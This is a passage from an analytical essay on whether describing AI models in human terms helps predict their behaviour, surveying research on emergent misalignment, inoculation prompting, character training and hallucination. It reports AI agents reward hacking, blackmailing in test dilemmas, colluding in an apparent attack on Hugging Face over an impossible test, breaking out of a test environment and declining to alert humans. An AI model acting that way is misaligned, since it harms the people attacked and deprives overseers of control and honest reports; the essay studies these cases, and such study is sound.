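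| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 28% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 56% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% |

A second example would raise the malicious character to about 40%. If the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, all three characters would probably have written it, and the weights would hardly have changed. Real training adjusts billions of numbers in small steps and may not follow the formula exactly, but if the theory is right, the same answer should teach a model different things depending on what the user asked for.

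Cotra adds on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, after learning to imitate text, agents go through reinforcement learning, in which developers set them difficult tasks and reward success. She thinks agents learn concepts such as sacrifice and the collective from the text, and that the rewards make them pursue goals inventively. She also calls the resulting drives "in many ways alien", which is a reason not to expect agents to behave like ordinary people.

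Studies of models' internals give some support to the first two steps. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, these patterns were present after 0.22% of the first training stage, and adjusting them still changed the model's behaviour after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models encode the emotional content of text equally well before and after post-training. Both results suggest that post-training builds on what the model already contains. But they concern only a few traits and emotions, and a model can represent a trait without having a stable character.

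### Learning to cheat, with and without permission

The theory's best evidence is a result that most people would not have expected. Researchers led by Jan Betley trained a model to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code. The character theory explains this because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. The result is much harder to explain from the text alone, because insecure code and praise of Nazis have few words in common.

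Betley's group also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose. As the formula implies, those models did not misbehave broadly on the group's test questions. Because the code was identical in both cases, this result rules out the simple explanation that bad code makes a model worse at everything.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question through reward hacking, in the kind of training that companies use for their products. They found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave more widely, but did so much less when the instructions presented the cheating as permitted. Engineers call this technique inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has since used it in its own training. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school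 play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the comparison has limits. They tested models that seemed to have recovered, or never to have gone wrong, and changed the questions slightly to resemble the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but the average rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% when it had to format its answer as Python code.

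A third experiment is harder still to reconcile with a human character. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler. With an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character, some of them often called themselves Hitler. A program that reacts to familiar words would behave this way, whereas an actor given that order would keep to the usual part.

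Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that small cues call up different characters. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes human psychology less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster would have to learn from the training data which cue calls up which character.

### Teaching a model why

If training shapes a character, then teaching good values in one setting should improve conduct in quite different ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their tests, a model in a fictional dilemma had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and averaged its misconduct over the three tests. They measured the training text in tokens, the small pieces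 of text that a model processes.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in dilemmas much like the tests | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| More transcripts with such reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on the users' own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
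| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The second row is evidence against the view that a model simply repeats the actions in its training examples. Every transcript showed the assistant resisting a temptation very like those in the tests, yet the rate of misconduct fell by only seven points. The advice conversations had the same effect as about 28 times as much text that more closely resembled the tests, although the assistant in them only talked about a dilemma and took no action. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct. The pattern is familiar from raising children and training staff, where explaining a rule often works better than drilling it.

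In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. This would make sense if the model were playing a character, since there is no reason to expect a new name to make an ordinary program less honest. But a model might also behave this way by association if the word "Claude" had appeared next to good behaviour thousands of times in its training data.

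The stories don't have to be about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which featured a helpful person who began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. Another model then played a user asking for everyday advice. When this user turned rude, the trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never did so when the user stayed polite. In other experiments, the assistant picked up the quirks of helpful characters more often than those of dismissive ones. It also became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories about helpers whose body language, but not their words, suggested that they disliked spreadsheets.

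This strongly supports using human traits to forecast behaviour, although the researchers point out that it may conflict with the persona selection model. The assistant took on the traits of people in stories it had written for a user, whereas an author who writes about a vengeful woman called Alex learns nothing from this about the other characters in the book. If the models do select characters, they do not keep them as separate as a novelist would.

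Other results show that training a model to have a certain character can have little effect beyond the training setting. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on close copies of their tests lowered the scores on those tests without improving the results of separate audits. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. The model behaved worse in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once it had learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about bad ones. Anthropic's researchers, however, found that the benefit of their documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models and documents, so both findings may be right. Anyone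 who knows only that a model was trained on stories about good conduct should be cautious about predicting that it will behave well.

### Where a human comparison predicts badly

Marks and colleagues list mistakes that no competent adult would make. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its notes that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They explain that an author can intend to write a clever character but lack the knowledge to do it. On this view, the character tries to do human-like things, but the model's abilities limit what it achieves.

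The explanation is plausible, but it lets a defender of the theory dismiss much of the evidence against it by attributing any strange failure to the author. A narrower and fairer claim is that human terms may help people predict what an agent will attempt, but are a poor guide to whether it will succeed. A person skilled at advanced mathematics can almost certainly compare decimals, but a model with the same skill may not be able to.

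Patel, the best-known defender of human terms in this dispute, has been wrong even about what agents would attempt. He told Cotra that before the reports came out, he had doubted that AI agents could keep up a conspiracy, because it would collapse as soon as one of them informed on the rest. He also couldn't see why anyone would commit a serious crime over a bad test score. Both expectations are sensible for people, but the agents went ahead for the sake of a test, and the investigators found that the few that considered notifying humans decided against it.

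Patel explains this in the part of the interview on the dangers of anthropomorphising. Twelve hundred instances of the same weights, with similar prompts, are closer to one person than to a crowd, so if one is willing to join a plot, the rest probably are too. Human institutions depend on people growing up separately and disagreeing. Developers may also train whole groups of agents on a shared reward, which could make them far more cooperative than any group of people. Patel quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson's verdict on communism, "Great idea, wrong species", which meant that it suited ants rather than people.

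Training also offers a more direct explanation for some of Goedecke's four behaviours. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report states that the company had trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool, and that agents had set up message boards in the shared package service during earlier training. That training may be why agents joined the board so readily in July. Cotra points out that training cannot have reinforced the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face before. An explanation of the planning still has to refer to goals, but the teamwork is weaker evidence of a human-like character than it first appears.

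### Weatherby's objection to King Lear

The Anthropic researchers who studied reward hacking compared their finding to the story of Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*. Others call Edmund base, and he decides to behave that way. The researchers thought that a model which learned to cheat might similarly come to see itself as a wrongdoer. Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, attacked the comparison in The New York Times on 1 October. In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, Weatherby (2026) asks why experts discuss computer programs as if they had souls, and blames this habit for much of the panic about AI getting out of control.

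In the full column, which La Nación published in Spanish as *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*, Weatherby directly denies Goedecke's claim, saying that human terms do not help people predict what models will do. Developers train models to find their own way to a result, and looking up the answers to a mathematics test is one way. Weatherby argues that the difference between doing the algebra and finding the answer sheet matters only to humans.

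The experiments on permission count against that last point. Models that produced the same insecure code behaved differently afterwards, depending on whether the user had asked for it. The distinction between permitted and forbidden conduct comes from people, but it is present in their writing and affected what the models learned. "Cheating" therefore had some predictive value. The comparison with Edmund is harder to defend because he acts out of resentment. The results can be explained without any resentment in a model, as long as misconduct in one area makes other kinds more likely.

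Weatherby proposes seeing the Hugging Face agents as following a cultural script, a sort of cybercrime adventure that they absorbed in training and wrote as they went along. Henry Farrell and Shalizi make a similar argument in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, and reject descriptions of AI as either a parrot or a machine god. They expect agents to switch roles without warning because the training data contains every kind of story. They mention an agent that apparently paused when it realised it was part of an attack, then rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

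These critics are closer to Anthropic's researchers than their tone suggests, because both groups would predict an agent's next action by asking what usually comes next in such a story. Goedecke writes in a footnote that anyone who expects parrots trained on human text to act like humans already accepts the human-like view. But if "human-like" means only that, the two sides expect the same behaviour and need some reason other than prediction to choose one set of words over the other.

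The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) explains models' bad behaviour without appealing to characters. It argues that companies reward models for completing tasks, passing tests and pleasing users, and so get models that game the tests, hide things and flatter. This accounts well for cheating on an impossible task, but less well for Betley's models, which praised Nazis in ordinary conversation, where there was no test to game.

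### Forecasts written down in advance

Goedecke published the list of four behaviours after the investigators had described them, and anyone can pick out a theory's successes once the results are known. "Human-like" is also loose enough to cover both an agent that sacrifices itself and one that refuses to. Goedecke argues that people on the human-like side foresaw coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. A fair count would also include failed forecasts, such as Patel's. Goedecke concedes that being wrong about what AI can do is not the same as being wrong about whether it resembles people.

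The laboratory evidence is better, because researchers had a hypothesis before they ran some of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that their model was falling back on what it had read about AIs, so they added better stories to see whether its behaviour would improve. But they call their most striking result, the success of the advice conversations, surprising, and had not foreseen it even though they were thinking in terms of character.

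Both sides could settle more of this by writing down forecasts for situations that nobody has yet tried. An independent group would describe each situation, including the training, the tools and the instructions. Each side would give the probability of a specific outcome, and the group would then run the agents and score the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who had given an 80% chance that some agent would report the July plot to a human would have scored 0.64 on that question, and one who had given 10% would have scored 0.01.

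Only questions on which the two sides disagree are worth asking. The table lists three possible questions, with the forecasts that each view seems to imply.

| Situation | If agents resemble people | If training and wording decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no training in teamwork get an impossible task and a place to leave notes | They still help one another | They mostly work alone |
| One of a thousand instances finds evidence of a plot and can alert staff | With so many, somebody will | If the first few stay silent, nearly all will |
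| An order forbids a bad role, in words close to those used to train it | The bad role becomes rarer | The bad role becomes more common |

Dubiński's experiment with the Hitler persona already supports the right-hand column in the third row, though its results varied widely between training runs. The first row would separate human habits from trained ones, which the July attack cannot do. Cotra also asks whether agents behaved as they did because the task was impossible or because it involved hacking. She suspects it was the impossibility, since an agent with an impossible biology task also broke out of its test environment. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the whole set-up with other impossible tasks, but OpenAI no longer lets anyone run the main model involved.

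The test would need a third forecaster who has no theory and predicts that a model will do what similar models did last time. If neither side beat that forecaster, neither side's view of what a model is would have done much to improve its predictions.

A good score for the human-like side would not prove that people need human terms. A sceptic could use the persona selection model to make forecasts and report them in operational terms, for example that training on unrequested insecure code raises the rate of harmful answers elsewhere. To test the vocabulary, the organisers could randomly assign forecasters to two groups, give both the same facts, one in human terms and the other in operational terms, and compare their scores. If the group given human terms did better, Goedecke would have a strong answer to the AP. If the scores were equal, writers could choose their words for other reasons,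 such as length or the risk of misleading readers.

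## The case for mental words in a defined sense

A writer can say that an agent "wanted" something without claiming that it has an inner life, provided the writer also says what would make the statement false. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on definitions of mental words that include such a test since the 1970s. These definitions let writers keep the short sentences that defenders of human terms like. They also partly meet McDermott's demand for evidence, because other people can check the statements.

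### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered such a statement useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy's example is a thermostat, which he said can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as an opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he defended them partly to provoke people who thought all such talk sloppy.

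Mental words are most useful, he thought, for things whose structure people know very incompletely. This fairly describes a language model, since engineers have all its weights but can seldom identify a plan from them. Even someone with a complete program may be unable to observe its current state, or may find that a simulation runs a billion times too slowly. A repairer can often find a fault by asking what false belief would explain it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did much the same when they traced the attack to a mistake about the scorer.

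McCarthy was willing to apply mental words to machines, but he set strict conditions for each word. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, rather than as a whole "mind". The set of beliefs ascribed to a machine should change in response to observations, be as consistent as possible and make the machine's behaviour roughly rational. It should also be as small as possible, so a stone would have no beliefs.

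### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical energy through the machine. This would work in principle, but people use it mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to do this.

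An opponent therefore takes the intentional stance and asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals, the rules and its information. The prediction should allow for errors in that information. People can switch between stances as their task requires. After the July attack, for example, an engineer looking for the flaw in OpenAI's package service needed the design stance. An investigator asking why agents stayed in Hugging Face's systems for days needed the intentional stance to work out the agents' goals.

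Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because its opponent makes the same calculation when speaking of an "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead. This defends a writer who uses "believed", but it gives a sceptic no reason to use the word too.

Mental explanations can also explain too much. Dennett observed that when a prediction about someone fails, people first revise what they think that person knew or wanted, and only later question whether the person is rational. By making such revisions, an observer can make almost any behaviour look rational afterwards.

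### Interpretationism and its spare solutions

Interpretationism turns Dennett's method into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. On this view, a system has them if supposing that it does best explains its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) notes that the system need not be conscious or even intelligent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the problem that a thermometer might qualify. Dennett answers that the mental description must explain the thing better than a physical or engineering description does. A thermometer fails that test, and McCarthy's thermostat probably does too.

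Decision theory offers a way to state the view exactly. An observer looks for credences p, which measure how likely the agent takes each state of the world to be, and utilities u, which measure how much it values each outcome. They fit if every action the agent chose had the highest expected utility of those available,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

where a is an action and the sum runs over the possible states s.

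Suppose an agent in a test like OpenAI's has obtained a flag improperly. It can submit the flag at once or investigate the scorer first. Let q be the probability it assigns to the scorer checking where flags come from. Passing has a utility of 1 and failing 0. Submitting at once passes only if there is no check, while investigating first always leads to a pass but reduces utility by k. The expected utility is therefore 1 − q for submitting at once and 1 − k for investigating, so the agent investigates whenever q is greater than k. An observer sees it investigate, but at least three quite different agents would have done the same.

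| Agent | q | k | Submit | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced: nearly sure of a check, and finds investigating costly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cautious: doubts there is a check, but finds investigating cheap | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Intruder: knows there is no check, and likes breaking in | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

More observations can distinguish these agents. If the agents were credibly told in their instructions that there was no check, the convinced and cautious agents would submit at once, and only the intruder would carry on. If the penalty for investigating were 0.3 higher, only the convinced agent would still investigate.

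However, no number of choices can remove all the observer's freedom in assigning credences and utilities. The observer can multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number chosen for that state, divide the state's credence by the same number, and rescale the credences so that they add up to 1. Every expected utility then changes by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The convinced agent's choices would equally fit an agent that thinks a check is as likely as not but values every outcome nine times as much if there is one. Observers usually exclude this second agent by assuming that a pass is worth the same whether or not there is a check. That assumption is simpler, but the observer cannot confirm it from the choices.

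Simplicity therefore helps to justify an interpretation where evidence alone cannot. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use a standard from Dennett's later work, that a pattern is real if it can be used to give a description shorter than a complete record of the physical details. An interpretation of an agent meets this standard if the beliefs and desires it attributes to the agent, plus a list of the actions that don't fit them, are shorter than a log of everything the agent did.

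An interpretation also needs to be stable across prompts. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o gave far more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python code. An observer could keep the interpretation by adding that the model's desires change with the answer format, but each such addition makes the description longer and less useful for the next prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this stability as the crucial question about the desires of language models. They think the models' behaviour in games suggests real plans, but find the data inconclusive. Keeling and Street are more confident, and cite Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants.

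The evidence about beliefs is better because researchers can look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. A second program used the model's internal numbers to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Other studies found that changing such internal states changes a model's output, so the model uses the information. An observer who can read p from a model's internal states has much less freedom in choosing u.

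### "The agent wanted to pass the test"

McCarthy proposed calling a machine's output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Under the same approach, "the agent wanted to pass the test" is a claim about what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

| Change to the task | If the agent wanted to pass | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
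| An honest solution becomes easy to find | It submits the honest solution | It breaks in anyway |
| The instructions explain how the scorer works | It stops investigating the scorer | It investigates as before |
| Staff cancel the test but leave the tools connected | It stops | It continues the attack |
| Helping other agents would cost it its own pass | It refuses | It helps |

The July records provide evidence about the last row, while the other three rows remain guesses. Some agents joined experiments that put their own results at risk, so "the agents wanted to pass" is false of them, at least as a complete account. "They wanted the group to find a solution" fits them better. "Wanted to pass" better describes agent 49903, which refused to take such a risk. A writer who had not worked out the predictions would probably have used one verb for all the agents.

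McCarthy noted that predictions of this kind assume one thing changes while everything else stays the same, which is easy to arrange in a simplified theory but often impossible in the world. In his example, two ski instructors watch a film of a pupil falling and agree that bending the knees would have kept the pupil upright. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing.

Language models are easier to study than skiers, because a researcher can repeat an experiment with one sentence changed. But that change may have effects the researcher didn't intend. An agent told that the test is over might stop because it no longer needs to pass, or because the message makes it more likely to act like someone being watched. Researchers would need to try several wordings to see whether the result holds.

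### Shanahan's two proposals

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London has suggested two ways to use mental words about language models without being misled. The earlier one, from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), is to keep in mind what the model computes. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", seemingly to ask about history, the model computes which words are likely to come next given the statistics of human text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation.

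Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the system built around it. A bare model that produces "Burundi is south of Rwanda" knows this only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but a simple question-answering program lacks them in the full sense because it cannot check its sentences against the world.

This reminder can turn into what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict text does nothing except predict text. That inference confuses the goal of training with everything the trained system can do, and ignores later training for other goals. Shanahan does not make this mistake. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he regrets sentences that invited such a reading and explains that he was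 asking when a word is appropriate.

Shanahan gives the example of a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water and can go and look, then report back. He considers this the kind of situation in which the word "belief" was originally used, and thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. OpenAI's agents could similarly open a folder on a computer, find that a file was missing and change their next command. By Shanahan's standard, "believed" therefore suits them better than it suited the chatbots of 2022.

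The other proposal, from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds's *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), is to describe dialogue as role play. The model and its surrounding software are a simulator, and the characters it produces are "simulacra". A writer can then say that the character wants to survive without attributing the desire to the program, much as a theatre critic says that Macbeth wants the crown. The persona selection model later added a theory of how training selects the character.

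Role play is a good description of a chatbot that talks about its fears, but that description is less reassuring when the chatbot can use tools. Shanahan and his co-authors concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one then "starts to look a little moot". For example, Hugging Face had to replace its compromised credentials whether or not the intruders were role-playing.

### Weights, instance or character

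The grammatical subject of "wanted" matters as much as the verb, because a language model offers several candidates and each needs a different test.

| Who "wanted to pass" | What the sentence claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Runs of this model generally pursue a pass | Count how often they do so over many runs and prompts |
| The instance | What this run did depended on what would lead to a pass | Repeat the run from the same point with one fact changed |
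| The character | The part the model was playing includes this aim | Keep the task and change the part |

In most reports on the July attack, "the agents" refers to instances. "GPT-5.6 Sol wanted to pass" would be a claim about the weights, which one dramatic run cannot support. Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing the character when they gave the AI in their scenarios a name other than Claude and found that it behaved worse.

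Even an instance is harder to define than it seems. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose argument Keeling and Street quote, points out that in a conversation with ten exchanges, ten copies of a model in ten data centres might each process one exchange, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Birch concludes that users who sense one companion throughout are under an illusion.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He argues that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the thread of the conversation and its memory, whatever hardware runs it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart even though it exists on many machines around the world. This account of identity is convincing,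 and it suits agents, whose accumulated text guides their next action. But it doesn't show that the entity has a mind, since a shopping cart has none.

Keeling and Street argue that the character does have a mind, in the interpretationist sense. They begin with a case that seems to count against them. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, and Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the Queen and Roberta's desire to keep the game going, which also explain what Roberta does when she drops the part. Attributing minds to the characters as well as the players would explain nothing more, so the Queen doesn't need her own.

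Keeling and Street say a language model has no equivalent of Roberta, because the underlying program has no coherent psychology apart from its characters, so it is simplest to attribute the beliefs and desires to the character. They deny that the character is just the user's projection, like Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can make a prediction about a chatbot and see whether it comes true, but a second castaway would have no reason to make the same predictions about Wilson as the first. They exclude thin characters, such as a pirate prompted by "You are a pirate", because that instruction explains the pirate talk well enough.

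This argument assumes that no single mind with its own aims lies behind the roles a model plays, and later research could overturn that assumption. Companies now train one set of weights to succeed at thousands of tasks in many roles, which might produce an aim that persists across them. If the same aim appeared in every role, attributing it to the model would be simpler than attributing it to each character separately.

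### Two complaints about definitions

People who want to remove human terms can object that readers never see the definition. Someone who reads only an article's headline will miss a definition in the third paragraph. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes the habit of inferring a mind in anything that converses as instinctive, and suggests that it guides most users even though chatbots deny having beliefs when asked. Shanahan, like Bryson, considers mental words harmless for simple devices such as watches, because nobody asks a watch to try harder, whereas people do ask this of chatbots, sometimes with success.

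Chalmers attaches the warning to the word itself. A system has a "quasi-belief" if observers can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and the term leaves open whether it has a real one. The term is useful in a seminar, but a newspaper reader would probably take "quasi" to mean "fake", which Chalmers does not claim. A reporter could instead use the ordinary word and describe the test that supports it: "The agent wanted to pass, and gave up the attack when researchers showed it an easier way." If nobody has run the test, the reporter can write "probably wanted" and say what the guess is based on.

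Defenders of human terms can object that a defined "want" leaves out too much of the ordinary meaning. A person who wants a job will be disappointed not to get it, and may resent whoever does. Neither reaction follows from a "want" defined as a set of numbers that fits some choices, yet Goedecke relies on this kind of social expectation to predict how agents behave. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and sidesteps the more interesting question of experience. The difference between the two senses can also matter morally, since on one theory that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, a being can be harmed if its desires go unsatisfied. Readers who meet a technical "want" may assume that it has the same moral significance.

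McCarthy's rule of one quality at a time addresses part of the complaint. If agents that lost a contest then obstructed the winners, to their own disadvantage, that would be evidence for something like resentment, and a writer could report that quality separately with its own test. The rule works less well for feelings. A writer could define "afraid of shutdown" to mean only that an agent acts to prevent its shutdown, but that definition leaves out the part of fear that most readers care about, and "tries to prevent its shutdown" is clearer.

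## What "hallucinating" says about errors, and the proposed replacements

Engineers gave "hallucination" a technical definition long ago. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, defines it as false information that a language model outputs. Critics reply that the word's ordinary meaning still misleads people about why models make errors, and they have proposed at least half a dozen replacements. Researchers now know enough about the causes of these errors to check both the complaint and the replacements.

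### From enlarged photographs to chatbots

In computer vision, "hallucinating" referred to a useful ability. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) described a program that enlarged small photographs of faces. It had learned how light and dark usually vary across a face, and it used this to add detail that the camera had not recorded. The enlarged pictures had 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and Baker and Kanade called the extra ones "in effect, hallucinated". Ziwei Ji and colleagues, in a survey quoted in the OpenAI forum discussion *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, note that vision researchers took advantage of such hallucination rather than avoiding it.

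People who worked with text had already used the word for a fault. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found it in a 1982 report by John Tait on FRUMP, an early program for analysing texts. FRUMP tended to find what it expected in a text, whatever the text said, and Tait called this the "hallucination of matches". He thought the program should probably produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. OpenAI's researchers recommend much the same today.

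By 2018, researchers working with Google were using the word for machine translations that were fluent but had little to do with the original. In January 2023 The New York Times still had to explain the term. Its example, which Grammarphobia (2023) reproduces, was a chatbot claiming that Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. Chatbots often have no source text to match, as translations do, so the word came to cover any failure to match the facts.

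The writer Naomi Klein has accused the industry of settling on "hallucinate" because it lets companies admit that the machines make errors while feeding the myth that they have minds. Pearson sympathises with the suspicion but points out that the term is decades older than the products, so companies didn't invent it for that purpose, even if they benefit from it.

### How text prediction produces falsehoods

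In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, show that training a model to predict text will produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

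Their proof compares two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. In the recognition task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can attempt it, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two tasks are related by

err ≥ 2 × err_rec − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_rec is the share of statements it misjudges in the recognition task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

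For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It therefore classifies the random errors correctly and the valid statement incorrectly, and err_rec is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

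A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because people rarely write that way and text prediction trains a model to match what people write. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from a model's training text by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times.

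Rare facts are only one cause of errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out first correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. They often invent references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

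The theory also depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted only what was in the training documents as true. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is never true in practice, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

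### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

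p − (1 − p) × L

The table applies this to a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess | Better choice | Guess only if more likely right than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Guess | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Guess | 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain | 75% |
| 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain | 90% |

Most benchmarks use the first row, where even a wild guess scores better on average than leaving the question blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first.

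Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide when to guess. In their 2026 paper, they ran four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The error rates below are calculated from their published scores.

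| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
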